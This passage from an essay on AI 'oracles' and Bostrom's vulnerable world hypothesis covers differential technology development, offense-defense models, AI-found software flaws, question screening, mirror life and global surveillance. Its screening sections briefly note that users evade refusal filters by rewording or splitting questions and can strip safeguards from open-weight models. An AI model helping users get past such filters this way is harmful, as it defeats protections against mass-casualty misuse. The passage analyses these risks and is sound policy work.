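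An oracle would have shortened the warning time before the first atomic bomb. Once physicists had the basic measurements, it could have done Frisch and Peierls's calculation in minutes, and it might have steered engineers away from bomb designs that failed. It could not have built the plants that made the enriched uranium and plutonium. If it had saved two years, about four and a half years would still have passed between the discovery of fission and the first test. But in Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, nobody needs such plants. The only warning time is the time people spend working out the method, and an oracle would remove nearly all of it.

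### Differential technological development

Bostrom proposes reducing the gap through differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually develop every technology they can, because the order still matters. Ideally the protection comes first, but where it can't, Bostrom wants the gap to be short enough for people to survive it through other countermeasures or luck. For example, he recommends faster work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programs.

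The principle doesn't fit the original urn model, in which nobody knows a ball's color before drawing it. Bostrom therefore suggests imagining balls with different textures, which give some clue to their colors.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a more general tool for governments and research funders. Bostrom's original principle was about existential risk, while theirs can apply to any specific risk that one technology creates and another can reduce. Their model is climate policy, in which governments sped up low-emission energy. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology:

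- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant that burns fossil fuel.
- Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but reduce the harm, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does.

The journal version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), dropped Bostrom's term but kept the approach. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to change the timing of its arrival. The researchers found that this is sometimes possible.

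Anders Sandberg, who worked on both versions, examines the conditions for success in a separate chapter. He writes in *Differential Technology Development* that people can foresee a danger most easily when it follows from a defining feature of the technology. For example, physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. It also helps if a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly.

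People still make serious mistakes about which research is dangerous. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber. An oracle might have warned the censors, but one that went straight to a finished technique would skip the small steps that help people see a danger coming.

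Speeding up protection is easier than banning a weapon in one respect, because a single funder can pay for a protective project, while a ban fails if one country or company ignores it. Sandberg's review of past bans found that they tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. A Type-1 black ball would often meet both conditions.

### Whether more effort helps attackers or defenders

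An oracle adds to the research capacity of both attackers and defenders, and it is not obvious which gains more. Researchers discuss this as the offense-defense balance, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to cost, damage, the incentive to attack and several other things.

In their 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the balance between offense and defense changes as both sides invest more. They found that in several kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first but helps defenders once it is high enough.

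A simple model of software security shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share *p* of them, independently. If defenders repair a share *f* of the flaws they find, then:

flaws that attackers can use = 100 × *p* × (1 − *fp*)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair one in eight |
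|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

When defenders repair everything they find, attackers do best if each side finds half of the flaws. Beyond that point, more searching by both sides helps defenders, because they find almost everything the attackers do. But if defenders repair fewer than half of the flaws they find, more searching always helps attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies will invest in defense.

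The pattern does not hold for every weapon either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely and that missiles, for example, probably favor the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that developing AI for defense may speed up attacks, because the same abilities often serve both.

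Defenders can also gain time by slowing attackers down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who try to get through several layers of computer security before anyone detects them. In the model, a small improvement in defenders' speed relative to attackers' can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can get that advantage by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting how fast data can leave a system. Similar delays might work for a weapon that requires scarce equipment, but not for one that people can make from household materials.

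### How fast people repaired software flaws in 2026

Software provides a current measure of how far fixing problems can lag behind finding them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the security flaws its Claude models find in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. These were the totals on November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
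| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12 percent of the reported flaws. More than half of the reports had gone to them without outside review, so some of the flaws may not be real.

According to Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress in software security used to be limited by how quickly flaws could be found, but is now limited by how quickly they can be checked, reported and repaired. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design repairs.

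The backlog has probably grown since. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard listed 26,153 possible flaws and 421 repairs around the end of August. By early November, the models had found almost 12,000 more possible flaws, but maintainers had repaired only 208 more. At that pace, repairing the rest of the reported flaws would take about four years.

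This estimate is rough. Anthropic says it misses some repairs, and maintainers may reasonably decide that some flaws are not worth fixing. The flaws may also be less serious than the models' ratings indicate. Garrity reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. He also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 repairs when its dashboard reported 421. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had criticized the company in June for withholding details others needed to check its claims. Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November after finding duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

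Organizations that control their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that companies using another Claude model on their own software repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organizations had staff to do the repairs and did not need to persuade a volunteer to make time.

Software is also a fairly easy case for defenders. Anthropic reported the flaws privately and initially gave its strongest model only to selected partners, so defenders had a head start. A software repair costs almost nothing to copy once written, though it protects only the people who install it, whereas vaccines and protective masks must also be manufactured. The totals measure delays in repair, not how long attackers had a usable method, so they are only indirect evidence about the defense gap.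 But they support premise 5 because they show that an AI system can find problems much faster than people fix them, even when it works for the defenders.

### Defenses in place before the attack

The optimistic reply to premise 5 is that people could use the oracle to design defenses before anyone finds the weapon. Sandberg describes a broader argument that safe superintelligent AI could detect and solve nearly any other global risk. Supporters of this view want to develop such an AI before anyone develops other dangerous technologies.

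Preparation can shorten the gap far more than speed can. In the table of attack and defense steps, the gap with an oracle is 17 months. If defenders had already designed, tested and produced the countermeasure, they would still need 1 month to recognize the threat and 12 to deploy the defense. The attack takes 12 months, so the gap would be 1 month. If they had also deployed the defense, there would be no gap.

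This works best for a defense that doesn't depend on knowing the exact threat. Sandberg's examples include vaccines against whole classes of viruses, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and encryption that can resist quantum computers, which could eventually break most of the encryption people use today. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first finished standards for the new encryption in August 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer powerful enough for such an attack. But an attacker who has already stored messages encrypted the old way may still be able to read them later.

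People also have to use the defenses they have. An oracle could design a better defense, but it could not make people use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks to prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg notes that resentment in the military delayed the locks for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

A more serious problem is that some attacks may have no practical defense. Bostrom warns that differential technological development cannot by itself solve a vulnerability if destruction remains easier than protection even when technology is fully mature. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives an example: a very capable protein-prediction model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. Sandberg also allows that even a superintelligence may be unable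 to handle some risks.

A defense can also be too expensive. If protecting one person from a particular weapon cost $100, protecting 8 billion people would cost $800 billion, or a little under 1 percent of world GDP. Governments might pay that once. But if an oracle helped attackers find 50 different weapons, each requiring its own defense, the bill would be $40 trillion. Defenders would have to pay for all 50 defenses because an attacker needs only one weapon. Broad defenses would cost much less if they worked against most of the weapons.

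Premise 5 is therefore plausible for a new weapon that is quick to use and requires a specific defense, but it is not necessarily true. People could make it false for some threats by asking an oracle for defenses first and then spending the years needed to install them. If a weapon had no affordable defense, they would remain undefended however early they started. They would have to keep the answer from spreading or stop people from using it, and the surveillance needed for this would also take years to build.

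## Choosing which questions to ask

Selective questioning means limiting an oracle's risk by choosing which questions to ask it and in what order. If a weapon has no affordable defense, people could avoid it by never asking an oracle how to make it. They could also confine the oracle to narrow fields, ask for defenses before capabilities, accept only answers with little detail, or ask how dangerous a line of research is before pursuing it.

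### Narrow fields

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that limiting an oracle to particular fields could make it safer, but only if people could verify the limit. The easiest limit to inspect is a filter that refuses questions on other subjects, but the system can still answer those questions for anyone who gets around the filter. Developers could instead leave the other subjects out of the training data, but it would be hard to verify that a capable system had not inferred some of the missing material.

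A narrow field can also contain dangerous answers. Drug discovery requires knowing how to avoid harming the body, which is close to knowing how to harm it. Urbina and his colleagues used a model that worked only on drug discovery to propose 40,000 toxic molecules.

Confining an oracle to one field would also reduce its benefits. One of the proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 applied a theorem about computer circuits to a problem in number theory, and an oracle that knew only number theory could not have found that proof. The same limit would rule out dangerous discoveries that combine facts from different fields.

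### Defenses first

Asking an oracle for defenses first is a form of differential technological development. This approach suits broad defenses, such as better air filters, because designing them takes little knowledge of any particular weapon. Asking for a specific defense is riskier because the answer may reveal the threat that the defense protects against.

Software already provides an example. Programmers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's page on its work on AI models anyone can download, describes an October 2026 test. Researchers used one such model, GLM-5.3, to turn unreleased fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

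People who ask an oracle for a specific defense may have to keep the answer private until everyone who needs the protection has it. A company that updates its own servers can do this, but it is much harder if the whole world needs a vaccine.

### Answers with little detail

Operators could also ask the oracle whether something is possible without asking how to do it. This protects people if the danger lies in the details, but researchers lose much of the time the oracle could have saved them because they must work out the method themselves.

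An operator who allows an oracle to answer only "yes" or "no" also needs to limit how many related questions a person can ask, and to notice when several people pool their answers. A single yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, but 16 of them can pick out one item from 65,536, which is enough to identify one molecule in a list of 40,000.

An answer without details is still dangerous if the idea itself is the hazard. In the story of the easy bomb, just confirming that ordinary materials could release the energy of the atom would have been enough to start people looking for the method.

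### Asking about the danger first

Researchers could ask an oracle whether an experiment is dangerous before they run it. This is most useful against a Type-0 vulnerability, because nobody involved wants an accident, so they have good reason to heed a warning.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project made one such assessment by hand. In 1942 Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion would create a temperature never before reached on Earth, which might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, informed his superior and ordered calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first bomb test confirmed this in 1945. But the report on the calculations, which Bostrom quotes, ended by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a "satisfactory experimental foundation".

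The Castle Bravo test showed how wrong an expert calculation could be. The lithium isotope that the designers had ignored contributed more energy than the one they had counted, and fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

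An oracle might have pointed out that the designers were assuming, without enough evidence, that the second isotope would contribute nothing. To calculate the true yield, it would have needed measurements of how that isotope reacts. Without them, it could only have given a wider range of possible yields or recommended an experiment.

Even that would be valuable, because most of the risk of a very unlikely disaster can come from errors in the argument that it is unlikely. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 percent. The total chance is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. If an oracle's review made an undetected error ten times less likely, the total would fall to about one in a million. Consulting several oracles would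 add less protection if they had all learned from the same data, since they might make the same mistake.

An oracle could also make it easier to wait. Bostrom imagines that careful calculations had left a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have tested the bomb anyway, because they feared Germany would get one first. If that work was all reasoning, an oracle 100 times faster could finish it in about five weeks. But if resolving the doubt required an experiment, the leaders would still have to choose between waiting and testing the bomb.

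For a Type-1 vulnerability, asking about the danger can create it. A government that asks whether a field could produce a weapon that is easy to make may learn that it could, and a helpful oracle might explain how. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can raise risk by producing dangerous information, and that it lowers risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure. One developer's caution may also achieve little if less careful developers soon get the same technology.

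The government could ask for a danger rating with no explanation, but then nobody could check the reasoning. Scientists who lost their projects because of an unexplained rating would probably try to guess the reason, like the banned physicists in the easy-bomb story.

### Textures in the urn

Selective questioning requires people to recognize danger before they have the answer, so it works only as well as the early clues predict which answers are dangerous. Bostrom includes such clues in an amended version of his urn metaphor, where a ball's texture hints at its color.

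Some dangerous technologies are fairly easy to recognize. Bostrom thinks the risk of an accident could be significant when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates conditions without historical precedent. He also says people should clearly avoid some work, such as developing biological weapons or a form of geoengineering that would let one person drastically change the climate.

Other black balls may look like white ones. In 1933, a screener who relied on expert opinion would have trusted Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and let Szilard ask his question.

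Bostrom changes the urn metaphor in two other ways that make selection harder. First, he imagines strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. An operator could correctly judge a question harmless and still receive an answer that made a dangerous discovery easy. Second, he replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in for "gold and glory, and citations". If one of them feels a suspicious ball and leaves it, the next can still take it.

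Some dangerous questions look harmless, which limits even a perfect screener. If one in five black balls comes from a question that looks exactly like a safe one, refusing every suspicious question still stops only 80 percent of black balls. Nobody would know the true share, since people can test a filter only on dangers they already know about. A filter that catches 99 percent of questions about known weapons may catch far fewer of the questions that lead to an unknown one.

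### How much screening has to catch

In the earlier model of draws from the urn, risk depends on the expected number of black balls before stabilization, *prT*. If an oracle multiplies the number of draws by *k* and screening stops a share *s* of the black balls, then:

expected black balls = *k* × (1 − *s*) × *prT*

The risk returns to its old level only when *k*(1 − *s*) = 1, so *s* has to be 1 − 1/*k*.

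| Speed-up | Share of black balls that screening must stop |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% |
| 5 times | 80% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 50 times | 98% |
| 100 times | 99% |

Small shortfalls in screening matter more as the oracle gets faster. If it speeds up discovery a hundredfold, screening has to stop 99 percent of black balls to keep the expected number at its original level. Screening that stops only 95 percent leaves five times that number.

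In the example where stabilization takes 50 years, ordinary research has a 39 percent chance of finding a black ball first. If research becomes ten times faster, the chance stays at 39 percent only if screening stops 90 percent of black-ball discoveries. The chance rises to 63 percent if screening stops 80 percent of them, and to 92 percent if it stops half.

These figures assume that stabilization takes a fixed number of years. If it takes a fixed number of discoveries, faster discovery adds no risk, and any screening reduces it. Stopping 90 percent of black balls would cut the chance of drawing one from 39 percent to about 5 percent, as long as the screening did not also block the discoveries that make the world safe.

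The condition is also too lenient because it assumes that screening covers every discovery, including those that people would have made without an oracle. Suppose ordinary research continues at its old pace without screening, and only the oracle's additional draws are screened. The expected number of black balls is then 1 + (*k* − 1)(1 − *s*) times its old level. It nearly doubles with a tenfold speed-up and 90 percent screening, and it rises with any speed-up unless screening is perfect.

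Persistent users weaken screening too. After a refusal, a person can reword the question or divide it into parts that look innocent. If each attempt is independent, a filter that stops 90 percent of attempts will stop only 35 percent of people who try ten times, which is too few even for a twofold speed-up. An operator could suspend users after a few refusals, but some harmless users would lose access.

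### False alarms

Suppose 1 question in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 90 percent of the dangerous questions but also blocks 5 percent of the harmless ones. The table shows how the filter would sort a million questions.

| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Only about 0.2 percent of the blocked questions are dangerous. If experts spent half an hour on each blocked question, they would need about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. They would also see about 555 harmless questions for every dangerous one, so they might start approving questions out of habit.

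A second, independent filter of the same quality could check the blocked questions before any person sees them. If the operator refuses only the questions that both filters flag, the number of refused questions falls from about 50,000 to 2,600, of which 3 percent are dangerous. But this rule stops only 81 percent of dangerous questions. If black balls get through at the same rate, that is enough for a fivefold speed-up but not a tenfold one.

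False alarms can also make people less safe. Someone designing a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as someone designing a weapon, a problem Anthropic faced with the researchers it stopped in September 2026. Blocking too many of these questions would delay defenses and could lengthen the defense gap.

### The unilateralist's curse

One operator's restraint is of limited use if other people can ask the same question. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", which affects people who share the same goals but judge the evidence differently. If any of them can act alone, even a very unwise action becomes likely once enough people can take it, because only one of them has to wrongly think the benefits outweigh the risks.

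Suppose each operator of an oracle has a 1 percent chance of allowing a reckless question in some period. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of *n* operators allows it is 1 − 0.99^*n*. The table compares this with the chance under a rule that nobody may ask the question until three operators have approved it.

| Operators | Chance if one can decide alone | Chance if three must approve |
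|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 8% |

The real chance could be lower than 63 percent if the operators follow the same guidelines, since they would then tend to make the same decisions. But shared guidelines could also lead them all to make the same mistake.

The approval rule works only if every operator obeys it, and some people will break rules on principle. In the late 1970s an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy protected the people who produced nuclear weapons from public scrutiny.

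A few lax operators can also undo the work of careful ones. Suppose 95 percent of dangerous questions go to operators who stop 99 percent of them, and the other 5 percent go to operators with no filter. Screening then stops about 94 percent overall, so with a hundredfold speed-up, the expected number of black balls is still about six times its old level. The true figure would probably be higher, because people with dangerous questions would look for an operator without a filter.

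### How long closed models stay ahead

The number of operators can jump when a company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards. If the companies with the best closed models screen questions, the screening therefore protects against a given question only until an open-weight model can answer it.

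On December 3, 2026, Raschka measured how many days open-weight models had taken to match earlier scores by the best closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In May, Epoch AI had found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in 2026 on an index that combines many tests.

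Open-weight models are further behind closed ones in computer security. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in this area, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor.

The gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind. Chinese companies have less access to advanced chips, and American companies are making it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on one widely used index, compared with 65 for the leading closed model. A large gap in scores can amount to only a few months if the best models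 have improved quickly.

None of these measurements shows when an open-weight model could find a black ball. General test scores may be a poor guide to scientific discovery, and an oracle might need more computing power than most people can afford. But that obstacle may not last long either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before. Even a nine-month lead is much shorter than the 29 months defenders needed in the earlier example. A company could also lose its lead at once if someone stole its model.

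### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

After the discovery of nuclear fission, physicists continued their experiments but tried to keep the results from Germany. Their attempt at restraint is therefore a test of withholding answers more than of not asking questions.

In early 1939 Szilard asked colleagues in the United States and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris not to publish research on whether fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The Paris group published its results in March and April. Days after the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military that nuclear physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any existing one.

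Restraint was more successful in 1940. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project.

The Americans still made mistakes. In June 1940 two physicists published their discovery of element 93, an important clue to making plutonium, and British scientists objected. American physicists then organized a committee to review papers on fission before journals published them.

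Bostrom credits Szilard with partial success in persuading scientists not to publish. Some resisted because they wanted their work published or considered openness sacred. The lack of publications was also a clue, as Flerov noticed in the Soviet Union. Oracle operators who suddenly refused every question about one subject could give away a secret in the same way.

The physicists had advantages that oracle operators might lack. Few laboratories could do the work, many of the leading researchers knew one another, and after September 1939 the war gave them a strong reason for secrecy. Even so, one group was enough to defeat the first attempt to keep results secret. If ten groups each independently had a 90 percent chance of cooperating, all ten would cooperate only about 35 percent of the time.

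Later attempts have not been encouraging either. Bostrom says efforts to withhold some research on bird flu may have backfired, because the public argument drew attention to the results. He allows that the record could be misleading, since nobody would hear about a discovery that scientists had kept secret.

### Mirror life

The warnings about mirror life are a closer test of selective questioning, because scientists are trying to stop the research before anyone succeeds. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

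In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page report on the risks. They argued that such bacteria might survive and spread if they escaped, because immune systems often can't recognize mirror-image molecules. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had considered mirror organisms a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

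Scientists' warning about mirror life shows that people can sometimes recognize a dangerous technology years in advance. The danger follows from mirror life's defining feature, its mirror-image molecules, and the scientists identified it mainly from existing experiments and established biology. An oracle could do much of this kind of work quickly. Mirror life would also resemble a Type-0 vulnerability at first, since only well-funded laboratories could make it and they might release it by accident.

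The scientists could publish their concerns at relatively low risk because mirror life was, by their estimate, "at least a decade away" and would require large investments. If it had been as easy to make as the bomb in Bostrom's story, publishing a 299-page report on it could have led to the disaster the report warned about.

The time available is uncertain. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) says scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years. If half of the remaining work is reasoning and an oracle does that half 100 times faster, the range becomes about 5 to 15 years. The Straits Times notes that progress in AI and synthetic biology is already bringing mirror life closer.

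The warning has led to further warnings and proposals. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic consequences, and that specialists met in Singapore on September 28 to discuss the issue. In July, RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life anywhere. The Economist has urged countries to refuse to fund such work, monitor orders for unusual biochemical ingredients and restrict AI systems that could help. The AI restrictions would amount to selective questioning enforced by governments.

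The biologist John Glass said in 2025 that nearly everyone considers creating mirror life a very bad idea, but Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving difficult. Cara (2026) describes scientists who want to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

One difficulty is deciding what to allow. The proposed rules would still allow mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body does not easily break them down. But learning to make more complex mirror molecules for medicine could also bring a mirror organism closer, which is an example of Bostrom's strings.

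The warning could also be a false alarm. British scientific advisers have noted that a mirror structure might help bacteria evade the immune system but make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news. Settling this by observation would require making a mirror organism. A mistaken ban would do relatively little harm as long as people could still develop the useful molecules.

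Some researchers have started working on defenses. In an October 2026 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, MacKenzie, Black and Pal proposed a test for mirror cells. It would use fluorescent dyes that might give off differently polarized light when they attach to mirror-image structures. According to News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a “mirror” cell*, the researchers have not shown that the test works on mirror organisms. Detecting a mirror bacterium would not stop it from spreading, but it could help people recognize the threat sooner.

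Nobody has created mirror life since the warning, but nobody was able to, so scientists have given up little so far by holding back. Restraint will be harder to maintain once a laboratory could succeed within a year or two, and harder still if many laboratories can. A weapon that people could make from everyday materials would be much more difficult to prevent this way, because restraint could fail if a single person ignored the warning.

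## Global surveillance as protection against a dangerous answer

Secrecy, bans and the threat of prison will not stop every attacker if selective questioning fails and people everywhere learn an easy way to cause mass destruction with common materials. Bostrom concludes that the only general protection left is preventive policing, which catches attackers while they are preparing.

How well surveillance works depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from ordinary activities. Police would have many more chances to notice months of work in a rented workshop than an afternoon's work at a kitchen table. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could already handle a considerable share of possible Type-1 vulnerabilities. An oracle could reduce that share, since a user could keep asking for a method that is quicker or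 attracts less attention.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes an imaginary system called the High-tech Panopticon to show what intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs identify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the video. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

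People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. AI programs and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways people could use such a system.

He suggests that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. That price is hypothetical, not an estimate of today's cost. The table applies it to 2019, when his paper appeared, and to 2026, using approximate population and GDP figures. The last column raises the price in line with US inflation.

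| | 2019 | 2026, same price | 2026, with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $140 | $140 | $180 |
| World population | 7.7 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Total cost per year | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Share of world GDP at market exchange rates | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Share of world GDP at purchasing power parity | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

In 2019 the total was below 1 percent only at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. The inflation adjustment may overstate the cost, because cameras and computing tend to get cheaper. The world could afford the surveillance either way, since governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024.

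Staff could be a large part of the cost. If the AI raised one false alarm per person per year and an officer spent five minutes on each, the world would need about 380,000 officers. At one false alarm per person per week, it would need about 20 million. At $20,000 a year each, those 20 million officers would take up about a third of the $1.2 trillion budget.

Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at $140 per person, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to develop this kind of capacity, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. But he says there are weighty arguments on both sides, and he does not conclude whether people should develop it, all things considered.

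### How many attempts the system could miss

Suppose that each of the roughly 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual makes one attempt, and that the system misses each attempt independently with probability *m*. Then:

chance that at least one attack succeeds = 1 − (1 − *m*)^8,000

| Share of attempts the system stops | Expected number of successful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
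| 99% | 80 | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 99.97% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 0.8% |

Even a system that stopped 99.9 percent of attempts would let about eight succeed. If one success is enough to devastate civilization, the system must miss fewer than about one attempt in 800,000 to keep the total risk below 1 percent. If a thousand new people tried every year for 50 years, it could miss only about one in 5 million.

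A surveillance system could miss far more attacks if each weapon destroyed only a single city. If each attack killed a million people, 1,200 successful attacks would kill 15 percent of humanity, so stopping just over 85 percent of the 8,000 attempts would keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold. The economic threshold might be harder to avoid. If the loss of 300 cities halved world GDP for over a decade, the system would have to stop more than 96 percent of attempts. Stopping 99 percent would prevent devastation in Bostrom's sense, but 80 million people would still die, about as many as in the Second World War.

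The system could also miss a larger share of attempts if fewer people were able to attack. In the earlier example of a public answer that takes a laboratory to use, only 4 of the 8,000 could act on it. The system could then miss one attempt in 400 and still keep the risk of any attack succeeding below 1 percent.

These calculations assume that each miss is independent, which is unlikely. If every miss came from the same rare breakdown, a system that stopped 99.9 percent of attempts on average would have only a 0.1 percent chance of letting any through. But attackers can learn from one another. A disguise that fools the AI once will keep working until somebody notices, and a patient attacker could wait for a breakdown.

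### Why the system would have to come first

A system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build, and winning political support would take even longer. Bostrom warns that people might have far less notice. A laboratory could publish an apparently harmless result, and the next week a blogger could explain how anyone can use it to cause mass destruction. In a bad case, governments would have only hours or days to respond.

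An oracle would also shorten the time before the discovery. Suppose a dangerous method is 20 years of research away and a surveillance system takes 15 years to build. If both projects start now, the system is ready five years early. If an oracle cuts the research to about 6 years, as in the earlier example, the system is almost 9 years late. The oracle could also help design the system, but even if this cut construction to 10 years, the world would still be unprotected for almost 4 years.

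Waiting for a clear warning could therefore be a mistake. Acting on a warning may also be hard, because officials could reveal the dangerous idea by explaining why they needed surveillance. Public support might come too late, since some weapons could kill billions in their first use.

International cooperation is slow even when everyone can see the danger. The Cold War superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades but achieved only limited disarmament, even though nuclear arms cost the world more than $10 trillion by Bostrom's calculation. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is often considered a great success, but governments signed it in 1987, 13 years after scientists identified the threat from certain industrial chemicals in 1974.

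One compromise would be to build the system in advance but leave most of it switched off. Governments could then respond quickly without watching everyone in the meantime. Bostrom acknowledges that this would bring some of the dangers of full surveillance, because whoever controlled the system could switch it on for other reasons.

### Dangers that come from governments

Surveillance of citizens does little to address a Type-2a vulnerability, because two governments that each gain by striking first may rush to attack however well they police their own people. Bostrom suggests that better surveillance could even make wars worse. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, drafting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

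*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a possible modern version of this danger. Some analysts fear that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable an impenetrable missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

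Surveillance can help if countries agree to use it to monitor one another's weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. They also note that AI itself is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead.

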